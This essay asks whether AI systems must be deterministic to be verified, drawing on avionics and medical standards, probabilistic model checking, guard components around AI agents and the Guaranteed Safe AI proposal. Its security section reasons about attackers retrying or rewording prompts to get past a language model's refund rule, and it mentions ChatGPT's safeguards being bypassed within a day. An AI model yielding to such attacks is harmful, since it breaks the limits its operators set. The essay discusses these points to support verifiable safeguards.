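# Must AI Systems Be Deterministic to Be Verified? Combining Proved Components with Probabilistic Behaviour

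## What determinism, probability and verification mean

Verification, in engineering, means showing that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. An engineer can show this by proof or by statistical evidence from tests and use. Both methods were developed decades ago for software that people wrote line by line. Many AI systems instead contain a learned component, such as a neural network, whose behaviour comes from training on data. Many also give different answers to the same question on different occasions, and engineers disagree about whether they must remove that variation before they can verify the system.

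*Reshaping the SDLC for Data- and AI-Centric Systems* (2026), a paper on how organisations develop software, describes determinism as a premise of traditional methods: identical inputs and state give identical outputs, so engineers can specify and verify correctness. For systems with learned components, it replaces correctness with "statistical acceptability within tolerance bounds". This contrast conflates several distinct ideas, including determinism and predictability, since a system can give the same output every time it receives the same input in the same state and still produce outputs that nobody expected.

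### Four terms

A model of a system is *deterministic* if the starting state and the inputs fix exactly one behaviour. Ladkin, Thimbleby and Thomas (2024), in *Deterministic v Stochastic Behaviour of Software*, use the program statement x ← x + 1 as their example. If x holds 4 before the statement runs, it holds 5 afterwards, and all other variables keep their values. If other variables could change in some unstated way, the statement would not fix what memory contains. When every step's effect on memory is fully specified like this, the starting memory and the inputs fix the program's whole sequence of states, and Ladkin and colleagues call the program "nominally deterministic".

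A *nondeterministic* model allows several behaviours without saying how likely each is. Edwards gives an example from the programming language C in *On Determinism*. The call foo(a=1, a=2) sets the variable a twice. The C standard does not specify the order, so a ends up as either 1 or 2, with no probability assigned to either result.

A *probabilistic* model allows several behaviours and attaches a probability to each. Edward Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley, shows why the probabilities matter in *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2015). Stray particles occasionally flip a bit in a computer's memory. A model that lets memory change arbitrarily between any two operations is useless, because it makes every outcome possible. An engineer can instead give each bit a very small probability of flipping and calculate how likely each outcome is.

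A system is *predictable* if someone with the available knowledge and computing power can say in advance what it will do. Ten thousand tosses of a fair coin will give between 4,800 and 5,200 heads with a probability above 99.99 per cent, so the total is predictable within that range although the model of each toss is probabilistic. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, predictability and determinism are "simply not logically connected at all" for humans and other finite agents.

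A short procedure from Lee's 2015 paper shows how a proof can replace testing every input. The procedure takes a 32-bit integer x and, if x is above 1,000, lowers it to 1,000. If x is positive, it then adds 1,000 and raises an alarm if the sum is negative. Suppose the specification requires that the alarm never sound. Since x is at most 1,000 before the addition, the sum is at most 2,000, far below the point where a 32-bit number overflows and turns negative. This argument covers all 4.3 billion possible inputs without any tests, provided that no other program overwrites the memory while the procedure runs.

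This kind of proof also works for systems that permit more than one behaviour. The C call above meets the specification "a is positive afterwards" whichever order the computer follows. To verify a nondeterministic model, an engineer shows that every behaviour it allows is acceptable. Lee notes that such a model can even be easier to verify than a deterministic one that covers the same cases, because it is often much smaller.

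### Determinism as a property of models

Lee (2021) argues in *Determinism* that only models can be deterministic, and that the word does not apply to the physical systems they describe. A model's determinism depends on which influences the engineer treats as inputs and which effects as behaviour, and defining behaviour requires defining an observer.

Edwards makes the dependence exact. Let s be the designer's specification of a system and c the choices that whoever builds it remains free to make, such as which circuits to use. Let i be the inputs that the model takes into account and e everything else that acts on the system, such as supply voltage or the time of day. Running the system, which Edwards writes as p, produces the outputs that the model takes into account, along with other behaviour b, such as heat and exact timing. The model is deterministic if there is a function d such that

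$$p(s,c)(i,e) = (d(s,i),\, b).$$

This means that only the specification and the recognised inputs affect the recognised outputs. The environment and the choices made in building the system may affect only b. A logic circuit passes this test even though its gate delays vary, because the model does not include delays. A C program that reads the current time passes only if the recognised inputs include the time and fine details of how fast the program runs.

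For example, a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and other software then picks one. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) describes how the software picks. A pseudo-random number generator supplies a number between 0 and 1. The software goes down a fixed list of tokens, adding up their probabilities, and picks the token that takes the sum past that number. If "approve" has probability 0.6, "refuse" 0.3 and "escalate" 0.1, the number 0.72 yields "refuse".

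Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, write this step in two ways:

$$Y \sim D(P(\cdot \mid S)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad Y = D(P(\cdot \mid S),\, R).$$

Here S is the information available to the system, P the network's probabilities, D the picking procedure, Y the output and R the internal state of the number generator. The output is a random draw if R is left out of the inputs, but the same machine's output is a function of its inputs if R is included and the weights and arithmetic are held fixed. Similarly, *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that a server processing many users' requests together in a batch could be deterministic if the whole batch counts as its input, while a single user, who controls one request in the batch, still sees answers vary.

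Lee treats determinism as a property of models, but *Modeling Time in Computing* (2008), a survey, calls it an attribute of the systems themselves, and philosophers ask whether the world is deterministic. Lee replies with examples from physics. Newton's laws allow more than one outcome when two billiard balls of different masses strike a third from opposite sides at exactly the same moment, while even quantum physics can be interpreted deterministically. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) makes the same point with a simpler example, building both a deterministic and a probabilistic model of the same two planets.

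For engineering purposes, the dispute is smaller than it looks. The 2008 survey defines a deterministic system as one whose current state and input values fix its future state. Anyone who applies that definition must first model the system by specifying its state and inputs.

In Lee's view, whether a system can usefully be called deterministic still depends on its physical behaviour, because a model is useful only if the physical system follows it closely. Lee calls this property fidelity. Chips have thermal noise and manufacturing defects, yet they carry out the same logical function billions of times a second for years without error. Someone who calls an AI system deterministic is therefore claiming that a model with stated inputs and outputs is deterministic, and also making the empirical claim that the hardware follows that model.

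### Deterministic software that nobody can predict

Ladkin and colleagues give two examples of programs that are deterministic but unpredictable in practice. One is the pseudo-random number generator. The same prompt always produces the same number, so engineers can test the generator. In principle, a person could work out that number by following the program's steps by hand. But for a well-designed generator, no available method predicts the number without running the generator, and deriving it from the program's formal meaning can take more computing power than anyone has.

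The other example is a line of arithmetic that a program repeats many times:

$$x \leftarrow \lambda(1 - x^2) - 1.$$

With λ = 2 and a starting value of 0.534, the next values are roughly 0.430, 0.631, 0.204, 0.916 and −0.680. (The ranges that Ladkin and colleagues quote for λ, around 3 to 4, belong to a related formula, x ← λx(1 − x), but this slip does not affect their argument.) Each value follows from the one before by school algebra. But the sequence is chaotic, and a small difference between two starting values doubles, on average, at each step. If two starting values differ by one billionth, their sequences become unrelated after about thirty steps, because 2³⁰ is roughly a billion. Ordinary computer arithmetic keeps about sixteen decimal digits, so after about fifty steps a computed value has no correct digits left.

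Now suppose the program runs for a very large number of steps and then sets y to 1 if x is below 0.5 and to 0 otherwise. On one machine with fixed arithmetic, y is the same every time, but nobody can say which value it will be without running the program. This repeatable value may also be wrong, because rounding can make it differ from the mathematically correct one.

Language models can also be sensitive to tiny changes in their input. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) adjusted the numbers that encode a prompt until the two likeliest next tokens were almost tied. They then tested a grid of inputs around that point, spaced one ten-billionth apart, and recorded the likeliest token at each. About 16 per cent of neighbouring points gave different tokens. Sensitivity is greatest near a tie, and the same experiments found long stretches where tiny changes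 had no effect. Still, anyone trying to predict such a model's output by general reasoning has to account for the unstable regions.

### Where the uncertainty in an AI system comes from

Hydari and Iqbal's running example is a customer-support agent, a language model connected to tools that look up accounts and issue refunds. When a customer disputes a charge, the agent asks a clarifying question on one run, checks the account on another, and recommends passing the case to a human on a third. An engineer might be unable to predict which of these the agent will do, for several separate reasons.

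Random sampling of outputs is the most obvious source of variation. A different draw can produce a different token, which can change the action and what follows. A deterministic program removes this source by either fixing the random number generator's starting value (its seed) or always choosing the most likely token.

A language model can give different outputs for the same input even when it always chooses the most likely token, because computers round their arithmetic. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that outputs under this setting varied with processor type, processor count and batch size. A program removes this source of variation only if it fixes the order and precision of each calculation.

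The environment also varies. The order database changes, a web page goes down, or the customer phrases the complaint differently. Hydari and Iqbal note that no seed can keep a database row fixed. Engineers can record outside responses and replay them in a test, but the deployed agent still uses a live database. Few useful systems would meet the conditions that Ladkin and colleagues list for full repeatability: hardware without intermittent faults, no persistent memory, and no connection to anything that keeps state, including a clock.

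The remaining obstacle to prediction is ignorance of what the trained network will do. If the seed, the arithmetic and the database all stay fixed, the agent's answer to each possible message is fixed too, but nearly all of those answers are unknown. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026), a study of how users judge whether they can foresee a system's behaviour, acknowledges that a completely deterministic system is in theory fully predictable to someone who has observed it in every possible context. Nobody can do this in practice, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 9.5 × 10⁹³ different sequences of just twenty tokens, as Hydari and Iqbal calculate. Determinism ensures that an observed answer will recur under the same conditions, but it does not help the engineer predict the answers to untried inputs.

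### Chance and ignorance

Some of this uncertainty looks like chance in the world, which statisticians call aleatory, and some is a gap in knowledge, which they call epistemic. Ladkin and colleagues illustrate epistemic uncertainty with a jar of Smarties. The number of orange ones is already fixed, but a person guessing it can reasonably think some numbers are likelier than others, and the odds at which that person would bet express those probabilities.

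The same throw of a die can be random to one observer and predictable to another. Suppose a robot hand throws a die in a closed room. Someone who films the release can calculate from the die's position, speed and spin which face will land uppermost, but someone who knows only the rough range of those quantities should give each face a probability of one in six. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs*, make the same observation about a coin and conclude that the distinction between epistemic and aleatory uncertainty is unambiguous only within a chosen model. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, offer engineers a working rule that uncertainty is epistemic if the person building the model sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. *Rethinking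 Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) argues that the distinction, as machine-learning researchers use it, is contradictory.

The distinction is fuzzy, but it changes what a guarantee means. If a refund system is said to have a one in 10,000 probability of error, this may mean that about one request in 10,000 goes wrong, so a million requests would produce around a hundred errors. Or it may mean that an engineer sees a one in 10,000 chance that the software contains a fault that ruins every request. In that case, a million requests will almost certainly produce no errors but could, very improbably, produce a million. Either kind of probability can apply to deterministic software. Its requests arrive unpredictably, so its failures can be analysed statistically.

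### Three positions

A *guard* is a simpler component that checks what a learned component proposes and blocks or overrides it when a safety condition would fail. In the refund example, a guard might reject any refund larger than the price of the order. The check compares two numbers, so an engineer can prove that it works without proving anything about the language model. That proof doesn't show that the rule is the right one. This guard would let through a full refund to a customer who had already received one. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software that generative models write, defend and test, prefers deterministic and formal checkers to learned ones wherever they exist. It accepts that the more these checkers cover, the more the remaining question is whether the specification is right.

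Some people hold that a system must be deterministic to be verified. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents' use of tools, argues that "behavioral verifiability is impossible without reproducibility". Others, including Ladkin and colleagues, favour probabilistic guarantees. They hold that uncertainty about complex software and its surroundings never disappears in practice, so the right guarantee is a justified statement of how likely failure is. A third group favours a guard, a small proved component that checks or overrides the unproved model so that the safety condition holds whatever the model proposes.

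## The case for requiring determinism

Safety arguments traditionally rely on proving that a system operates deterministically and safely across all its functions, according to *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024), guidance from the IET, a British engineering institution. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a thread on a mailing list for safety engineers, Chambers (2025) summarised an answer from Google's Gemini chatbot, writing that large language models are nondeterministic and that engineers cannot validate them by traditional means. He added that nobody can build them to a standard, because even their developers do not fully understand how they work.

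Several arguments lie behind this view, and some of them support a weaker requirement than determinism.

### Testing, repair and accident investigation

A test shows what a system did on one occasion, which is useful only if it indicates what the system will do later. If a deterministic program passes a test once, it will pass it every time, provided that the engineer has counted everything that affects the output as an input.

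A single passed test is much weaker evidence when a system's output can vary. Suppose a customer-support agent wrongly approves a particular refund request on one run in twenty. A single test will miss this fault 95 per cent of the time. To rule out a failure rate that high with 95 per cent confidence, an engineer would need 59 clean runs in a row, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. A suite of 1,000 test cases would then take 59,000 runs instead of 1,000, and each case could still fail on a few runs in a hundred.

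Repeatable output also makes changes easy to see. *Automatic amplitude generation with DiaGen* (2026) describes a program that generates the diagrams physicists use to calculate particle collisions. The same version and input files always produce the same diagrams, in the same order and with the same labels. A developer can compare two runs with ordinary file-comparison tools, and any difference means the input or the program has changed. Before the release, an AI coding agent found that the program was ordering some items by their memory addresses, which can create spurious differences between runs even when the physics is correct. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* (2026) similarly argues that if its pipeline is deterministic, what experts evaluate stays fixed, and they can trace any later difference to a change.

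Developers can also repair a fault more easily if they can reproduce it on demand. They rerun the failing case, change the code and check that the fault has gone. If a fault appears once in a thousand runs, one clean run after the repair is almost no evidence that the repair worked.

Accident investigators have a similar need. A log can show what an automated car did, but to find out why, they may want to rerun the software with one detail changed, such as a pedestrian standing a metre further left. Fresh random draws would confuse the comparison. However, investigators can replay the run exactly if the car records its random draws along with its sensor readings, so the car doesn't have to be deterministic in the driver's sense.

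### Proofs and security rules

A proof about a program may no longer hold after someone edits the program. A network that keeps learning in service changes its own weights, so a proof about last month's network may not hold for today's. ONR's *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation* (2021), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, raises the same concern about safety evidence in general. Continuous learning helps a system adapt to new surroundings, but the system's behaviour can drift and become unsafe.

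This argument supports freezing the system, which is different from making it deterministic. A network with frozen weights can still produce random outputs, and mathematicians can prove properties of their probabilities. A system that keeps learning after deployment can be deterministic if its learning procedure is deterministic and all the data it has received count as inputs.

The security argument is that a rule that usually holds gives little protection against someone who can keep trying. Suppose a language model is instructed never to refund more than the price of an order, and it follows this instruction in 999 out of 1,000 attempts to break it. An attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63).

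A deterministic model would stop an attacker from gaining anything by resending the same message. But the attacker could still reword it, and any wording that worked once would work every time, for anyone who copied it. So the security argument supports a rule that holds for every input, which a deterministic language model doesn't provide but a program that compares the refund with the price does.

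### Lee's argument from engineering

Lee's argument is about design. Scientists usually look for a model that fits something that exists, but engineers can also build something to fit a model. If the model is deterministic, they can work out exactly what it does and then concentrate on making the hardware follow it.

In *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lee says deterministic models were central to both the industrial and the digital revolutions. His examples are differential equations, digital circuits that run to a common clock, and programs that carry out one instruction at a time. Combining these models can produce a nondeterministic one. For instance, a braking program may determine every value it computes but not how long each computation takes, and the car's motion depends on when the brakes act. Lee proposes making the combined model deterministic. One of his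 projects, PRET, designs processors that give software the precise timing of digital circuits, and he concludes that deterministic models of cyber-physical systems are practical to build.

Only part of this applies to neural networks. A chip can carry out a trained network's arithmetic as faithfully as it runs any other program. But people wrote down the models in Lee's examples because they could reason about them, whereas nobody chose the function that training produces for that reason. Engineers can therefore build a machine that matches this function perfectly without knowing whether it will brake for a cyclist at dusk.

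### What avionics rules require of tools

Avionics has the most explicit rules on determinism. Its main software guidance is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published jointly with its European counterpart, EUROCAE. The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, recognises DO-178C and its companion document on software tools, DO-330, in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*.

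The explicit demand for determinism applies to tools, the programs developers use to write or check flight software. According to a report for the FAA, the US aviation regulator, DO-178B (the predecessor of DO-178C) allowed only deterministic tools to qualify, meaning those that gave the same output for the same input data in the same environment.

Companies told the researchers that they did not know how to demonstrate this, and the report concluded that the requirement was not realistically testable. A tool on an ordinary workstation shares its memory and operating system with other programs, so it was hard even to decide what counted as part of the tool. One vendor offered as evidence that its tool sorted the parts of each design by name, and that the company had analysed the behaviour of more than 6,000 designs. The analysis is a record of experience, much like the evidence that supporters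 of probabilistic guarantees use.

The FAA relaxed the rule in an instruction to its staff, Order 8110.49, which called the usual reading "too restrictive". Let T(x) be the set of outputs that a tool might produce from an input x. The strict reading and the FAA's wider one are then

$$\text{strict: } |T(x)| = 1 \text{ for every } x; \qquad \text{wider: every } y \in T(x) \text{ is correct for } x.$$

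The order's example is a drawing tool that stores diagrams in data tables. The user can't control the sequence of the table entries, which can affect the tool's output. Under the wider reading, this tool can qualify if its maker shows that every possible output is correct. A tool that always produced the same wrong file would pass under the strict reading but fail under the wider one.

The FAA kept the strict reading, which requires identical output, for tools that affect the final executable program on the aircraft. DO-178B also remains in use because the FAA's *AC 20-115D* (2017) lets companies with established DO-178B processes, including those for tools, apply them to new projects under certain conditions.

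DO-330 addresses determinism even for tools at the least demanding of its five qualification levels. *FTP1015 DO-330/ED-215 Annex A Table T-10 TQL 5* (2020), an informational paper from FAS, a user group of RTCA and EUROCAE, lists what a developer should supply at that level. It includes the means of ensuring that the tool is deterministic among the considerations that may affect qualification, and cites DO-330 for the requirement.

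FAS explains in another paper that a tool needs qualification only if it replaces or reduces a required process and nobody verifies its output. According to Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215 Benefits of the New Tool Qualification Document*, qualification aims to assure that tools are at least as dependable as the manual work they replace. An AI coding assistant could therefore vary from run to run without needing qualification, if people or qualified tools checked everything it wrote.

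For the airborne software itself, DO-178C has a broader purpose, which a report for the FAA quotes as producing software that performs its intended function "with a level of confidence in safety" that meets airworthiness requirements. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that DO-178C nevertheless assumes determinism, because developers must trace each requirement to code and each piece of code back to a requirement. This is the paper's interpretation of the guidance, and tracing requirements to code is different from getting the same output twice.

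### Frozen models and models that learn in service

Aviation regulators distinguish between models that stop learning before approval and models that continue afterwards. The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in service, from "learning" AI, which keeps changing. EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models frozen at the time of approval but not those that learn in operation. Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (September 2026) that EASA was moving towards separate requirements for different areas of aviation.

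EUROCAE and SAE International, an engineering standards body, have been writing a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation, numbered ED-324 and ARP6983. Slides from August 2025, titled *ARP6983 / ED-324* (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), describe the seventh draft. That draft covers only supervised learning, in which a model trains on labelled examples, and requires training to finish before deployment.

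The draft also limits how much can depend on the model. Aviation grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to level E, where it would have no effect on safety. The draft standard only goes up to level C, which excludes the two most critical levels.

Within these limits, SAE International and EUROCAE take what they call a performance-based approach, setting thresholds for performance and for acceptable error. They also treat a deployed model as ordinary software that is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. A model can therefore count as correct while misreading some images, provided its errors stay within the thresholds.

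The standard is late. It was scheduled in 2025 for publication in June 2026, but in November 2026 Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026), in *GURU*, still described it as in development. The first SAE ballot produced about 1,800 comments. EUROCAE lists supporting information for the standard, and a separate study of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, with a target of June 2027.

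### Industrial and medical rules

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four safety integrity levels, with level 4 the most demanding. The 2010 edition rates one AI technique, the use of AI to correct faults, as not recommended at levels 2 to 4, and makes no recommendation for or against it at level 1. A developer who uses it at levels 2 to 4 has to justify the choice to an assessor. The rating covers only fault correction, so it doesn't settle whether a safety system could use a neural network to recognise obstacles.

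Ladkin (2025) replied to that wider question in *AI Hallucination Cases* that nobody he knew who was working on the next edition of the standard saw any way for a deep neural network to meet its software requirements. Many of them were drafting a separate document, ISO/IEC 22440, on how critical systems might use such networks inside a protective structure. For code that language models write, Ladkin pointed to more than 50 documentation requirements and did not mention that the models' output can vary. These are one expert's remarks about his colleagues, but they suggest that the main difficulty is showing how the software came to meet its requirements.

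A draft annex to the European Union's rules on manufacturing medicines is a clearer example of a rule about output. It covers only "models with a deterministic output" and excludes large language models from critical uses. *Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models* reports that this draft is the only text it found that mentions identical outputs, and that the drafting group has since discussed allowing generative models depending on risk.

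The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used a similar idea in 2019, when it defined a "locked" algorithm as one that gives the same result for the same input. In 2026 papers on medical devices that use generative AI, the FDA and its Japanese counterpart listed reproducibility across repeated runs as one property to evaluate, which is a weaker requirement than identical outputs.

### Companies that put fixed rules around AI agents

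Some companies have built fixed rules around AI models without requiring the models to give the same output every time. MSBAI, an engineering software company, built GURU, a system of AI agents for tasks such as aircraft simulation and tracking objects in orbit. Learned models propose actions, a rules engine checks every consequential action against hard limits, and validated physics software makes the final decision. Language models translate users' requests and help users review evidence. Grosvenor and colleagues argue that control has to mean "a check that can refuse an action", and that telling a model to be careful is not enough.

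The company reports that its full workflow, tested on aircraft shapes the system had not seen before, raised the share of simulations that reached a stable solution from under 1 per cent to 74 per cent over 100 cases. The company is describing its own product, and the gain came from the whole workflow, so the result does not measure what the fixed rules contributed to safety.

*LLM Non-Determinism in Deterministic Processes* (Mandl, Mandl and Häusl, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for software development. Its process fixes the task settings and the conditions for an acceptable result before the language model starts. The model can then vary its work, but the result enters the official record only if it passes a final check.

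Chambers doubts that this kind of supervision can work everywhere. In a chemical reactor, a separate safety monitor could get the state of the plant from reliable instruments. In a self-driving car, any monitor would depend on an AI model to interpret video or laser scans of the road. Although his complaint began with nondeterminism, he suggests certifying safety-critical language models partly on statistical evidence: the amount and variety of their training data and the hours they run in a simulator without anomalies.

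### A frozen network is already deterministic

One objection to the view that these rules are really about determinism is that a trained network with frozen weights and fixed arithmetic is already deterministic, since it always gives the same output for the same input. An image classifier that mistakes a particular photograph of a lorry for open sky will make the same mistake every time. If determinism were enough, engineers could fix the arithmetic and certify the network for the most critical functions on an aircraft. The draft aviation standard does not allow this, even though it covers only models that have stopped learning.

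Engineers also don't know how a frozen network will answer inputs they haven't tested, as with the customer-support agent. In conventional software, they can often argue from the code's structure that one test represents a whole range of inputs. A network has no such ready-made ranges, and ONR's report illustrates how defects between test cases can go undetected.

People who rely on repeatability acknowledge this limit. The developers of DiaGen write, "Determinism concerns repeatability, not correctness", and they check the program's results separately. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) adds that repeatable output does not validate a tool, and that even validation evidence does not amount to formal qualification.

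A supporter of determinism can reply that it is necessary even if not sufficient. The FAA's order requires determinism for tools that affect the final program on an aircraft, but for other tools it allows outputs to vary if all of them are correct.

In this debate, "deterministic" can also describe how a system's behaviour is derived from its requirements. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* quotes an EASA research report on neural networks, which found that "the link between requirements and implementation is statistical rather than deterministic". In conventional software, a developer writes code to meet a requirement and can point to the lines that do so. A network's developer supplies examples and a training procedure, then measures how often the result meets the requirement. Making the arithmetic deterministic makes each output repeatable, but the link between requirements and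 implementation is still statistical.

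## The case for probabilistic guarantees

Supporters of probabilistic guarantees accept that developers can only measure how often a network meets a requirement, so they guarantee that the system will break its specification with at most a stated probability. An engineer can prove such a guarantee as rigorously as any other, whether or not the system is deterministic.

### Statistics for deterministic software

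Ladkin and colleagues respond to an argument that they say computer scientists meet every so often, that statistics cannot describe software failures because software runs deterministically. They reply that a deterministic program always succeeds or always fails on a given input, but nobody controls which input comes next. If some inputs cause failures and each input arrives with a certain frequency, failures have a frequency too.

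Let F(x) be 1 if the program fails on input x and 0 if it succeeds, and let O(x) be the probability that the next input is x. Then

$$\text{probability of failure on demand} = \sum_x O(x)\,F(x).$$

The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a component fails on a randomly chosen occasion when it is needed. The industrial standard IEC 61508 uses this measure. Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, show that a neural network's error rate on new inputs is the same quantity. Engineers can therefore measure the reliability of a hand-written program and an image classifier in the same way.

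Suppose a deterministic refund program gets the amount wrong whenever an order combines a gift card with a discount code. If one order in 2,000 combines the two, the probability of failure on demand is 0.05 per cent. The shop then emails discount codes to everyone who bought a gift card, and the share rises to one order in 50. The probability of failure rises to 2 per cent with no change to the code.

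If requests also arrive independently, the failures form a Bernoulli process, like tosses of a biased coin. In the days after the email, requests of the faulty kind would probably arrive in bunches. An engineer who still used the coin model would underestimate the chance of a day with very many failures.

Ladkin and colleagues describe a real case in which people used the same software differently and got different results. For years, the British Post Office apparently assumed that when its Horizon computer system gave a postmaster a wrong result, the postmaster was at fault. This assumption contributed to what some have called the largest miscarriage of justice in British legal history.

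The sum does not help against an attacker, because an attacker does not pick inputs at random. Security still needs a rule that holds for every input, and no amount of data on ordinary customers can replace it.

### Proving a probability step by step

To prove how likely a robot is to hit something, an engineer needs a *world model*, a mathematical description of the robot's surroundings and how its actions change them. One common kind, a *Markov decision process*, consists of states, the actions available in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each possible next state. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot reached that state.

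Suppose a robot has to cross a building. It can take a short corridor with a 2 per cent risk of collision, or a long route of three legs with a 0.1 per cent risk on each. The specification allows a collision on at most 0.5 per cent of trips.

A program called a probabilistic model checker can work backwards from the destination. At the start of the last leg, the probability of a collision is 0.001. At the start of the middle leg, the robot either collides on that leg or survives and faces the last one, so the probability is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.001999. At the start of the first leg, it is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.001999 = 0.002997. The long route therefore has a collision risk of about 0.3 per cent.

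In general, let p(s) be the lowest achievable probability of a collision from state s. It is 1 in the collision state and 0 at the destination, and everywhere else

$$p(s) = \min_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, p(s'),$$

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′. Taking the minimum over actions gives 0.3 per cent, which proves that some controller meets the specification. Taking the maximum gives 2 per cent, the worst that any controller could do. If a learned controller picks the route and nobody knows how it chooses, 2 per cent is all the engineer has proved.

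The engineer can also check a particular controller by putting its choices into the equation, whether they come from hand-written rules or a language model. The controller may choose at random. One that takes the short corridor on a tenth of its trips has a collision risk of 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.2997 ≈ 0.47 per cent, which meets the specification. It would break the specification if it took the short corridor on more than about 11.8 per cent of trips.

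Many models contain loops, which make the calculation harder. Suppose that on one trip in ten the robot finds the first leg blocked, returns to the start and tries the long route again. The unknown probability p now appears on both sides of the equation:

$$p = 0.001 + 0.1\,p + 0.899 \times 0.001999.$$

The solution is about 0.00311. For a model with millions of states, a checker usually starts from a guess and refines it by repeated substitution. A guess of 0 gives 0.00280 after one round. This is below the true answer, so a checker that stopped there would report a false guarantee. A guess of 1 gives 0.103, then 0.0131, then 0.0041. In this model, each of these three figures is a valid upper bound, so the engineer can stop as soon as one is low enough.

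### When the probabilities are not known

Engineers rarely know a risk as exactly as 0.1 per cent. Suppose they know only that the risk on each leg is between 0.05 and 0.5 per cent. The checker can then let each leg take any value in that range and calculate the extremes:

$$1 - 0.9995^3 \approx 0.15\% \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.995^3 \approx 1.5\%.$$

The engineer has now proved that the long route's risk is at most about 1.5 per cent. This is still lower than the short corridor's risk, so the robot should choose the same route, but the proved limit no longer meets the 0.5 per cent specification. To meet the specification, the engineer would have to show that the risk on each leg is at most 0.167 per cent, and proving a lower limit takes more test runs.

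Sometimes nobody can give even a range of probabilities. Suppose a porter may leave a trolley on any one leg of the long route, raising the risk on that leg from 0.1 to 1 per cent. The engineer can treat the porter's choice as nondeterministic, and the checker then calculates the risk for every option and reports the highest. Here the worst case is 1 − 0.999² × 0.99, or about 1.2 per cent, whichever leg the porter picks.

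The engineer might instead guess that the porter leaves the trolley out one day in ten. The average risk would then be about 0.39 per cent, and the robot would seem to meet its specification. But if the porter started leaving the trolley out every day, the true risk would be 1.2 per cent. The worst-case figure holds whatever the porter does.

Worst-case analysis can also be too pessimistic to be useful. If an engineer assumes that a pedestrian could step into the road anywhere and at any time, only a parked car can be proved safe. To get a useful guarantee, the engineer has to rule out some behaviour, and the guarantee then holds only if people don't behave that way.

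### Why random behaviour can be safer

A building has two doors, and a night guard can watch only one at a time. Each night an intruder tries one of them. If the guard follows a fixed schedule, an intruder who learns it can always pick the other door and avoid being caught. If the guard tosses a fair coin each night, every attempt has a 50 per cent chance of failing, whichever door the intruder tries.

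If the guard watches door A with probability q, an intruder who knows q tries the door with less cover, so the guard catches

$$\min(q,\, 1-q)$$

of all attempts. This is largest when q is one half. Every deterministic schedule has q equal to 0 or 1 on any given night, so the worst case is zero. An intruder who comes back on five nights has only a 3 per cent chance of getting past a random guard every time.

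The guard's coin can be biased. If a break-in would cost £3 million at door A and £1 million at door B, the guard should watch door A three-quarters of the time. The expected loss per attempt is then £750,000 at either door. A guard who always watched door A would lose £1 million to every intruder who chose door B.

This works only if the intruder can't predict the coin flips. A pseudo-random generator whose seed the intruder knows gives no more protection than a published schedule.

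Random choices do not help the robot, because no opponent is trying to predict its route. If a Markov decision process has finitely many states and the controller can always see the current one, some deterministic controller achieves the lowest possible collision risk. Banning random behaviour would therefore not raise the robot's lowest achievable collision risk, but it would make the night guard useless against an informed intruder.

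### Guaranteed Safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes this kind of reasoning as a general approach to AI safety. Its 17 authors include the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Under the proposal, developers of sufficiently risky systems would have to supply a quantitative safety guarantee rather than rely on tests alone.

Their main complaint about testing is that it can miss serious failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months before releasing it, but users found ways around its safety precautions within a day. Test results can also go out of date. If a self-driving car covers a million miles safely, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles, but that rate could rise if other drivers become more aggressive once they get used to such cars.

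A Guaranteed Safe AI system has three parts besides the AI itself. A world model describes how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. The world model is necessary because whether an output is harmful often depends on context. For example, a 50-milligram dose may cure one patient and poison another. The AI can remain a black box, because the guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI was built.

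Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

| Part | Lowest level | A middle level | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 3: probabilistic models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 5: none, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | 0: none | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in every context |
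| Verifier | 0: no quantitative guarantee | 4: automated search for inputs that cause failures | 10: a proved bound on the probability of failure, with a proof short enough for people to check |

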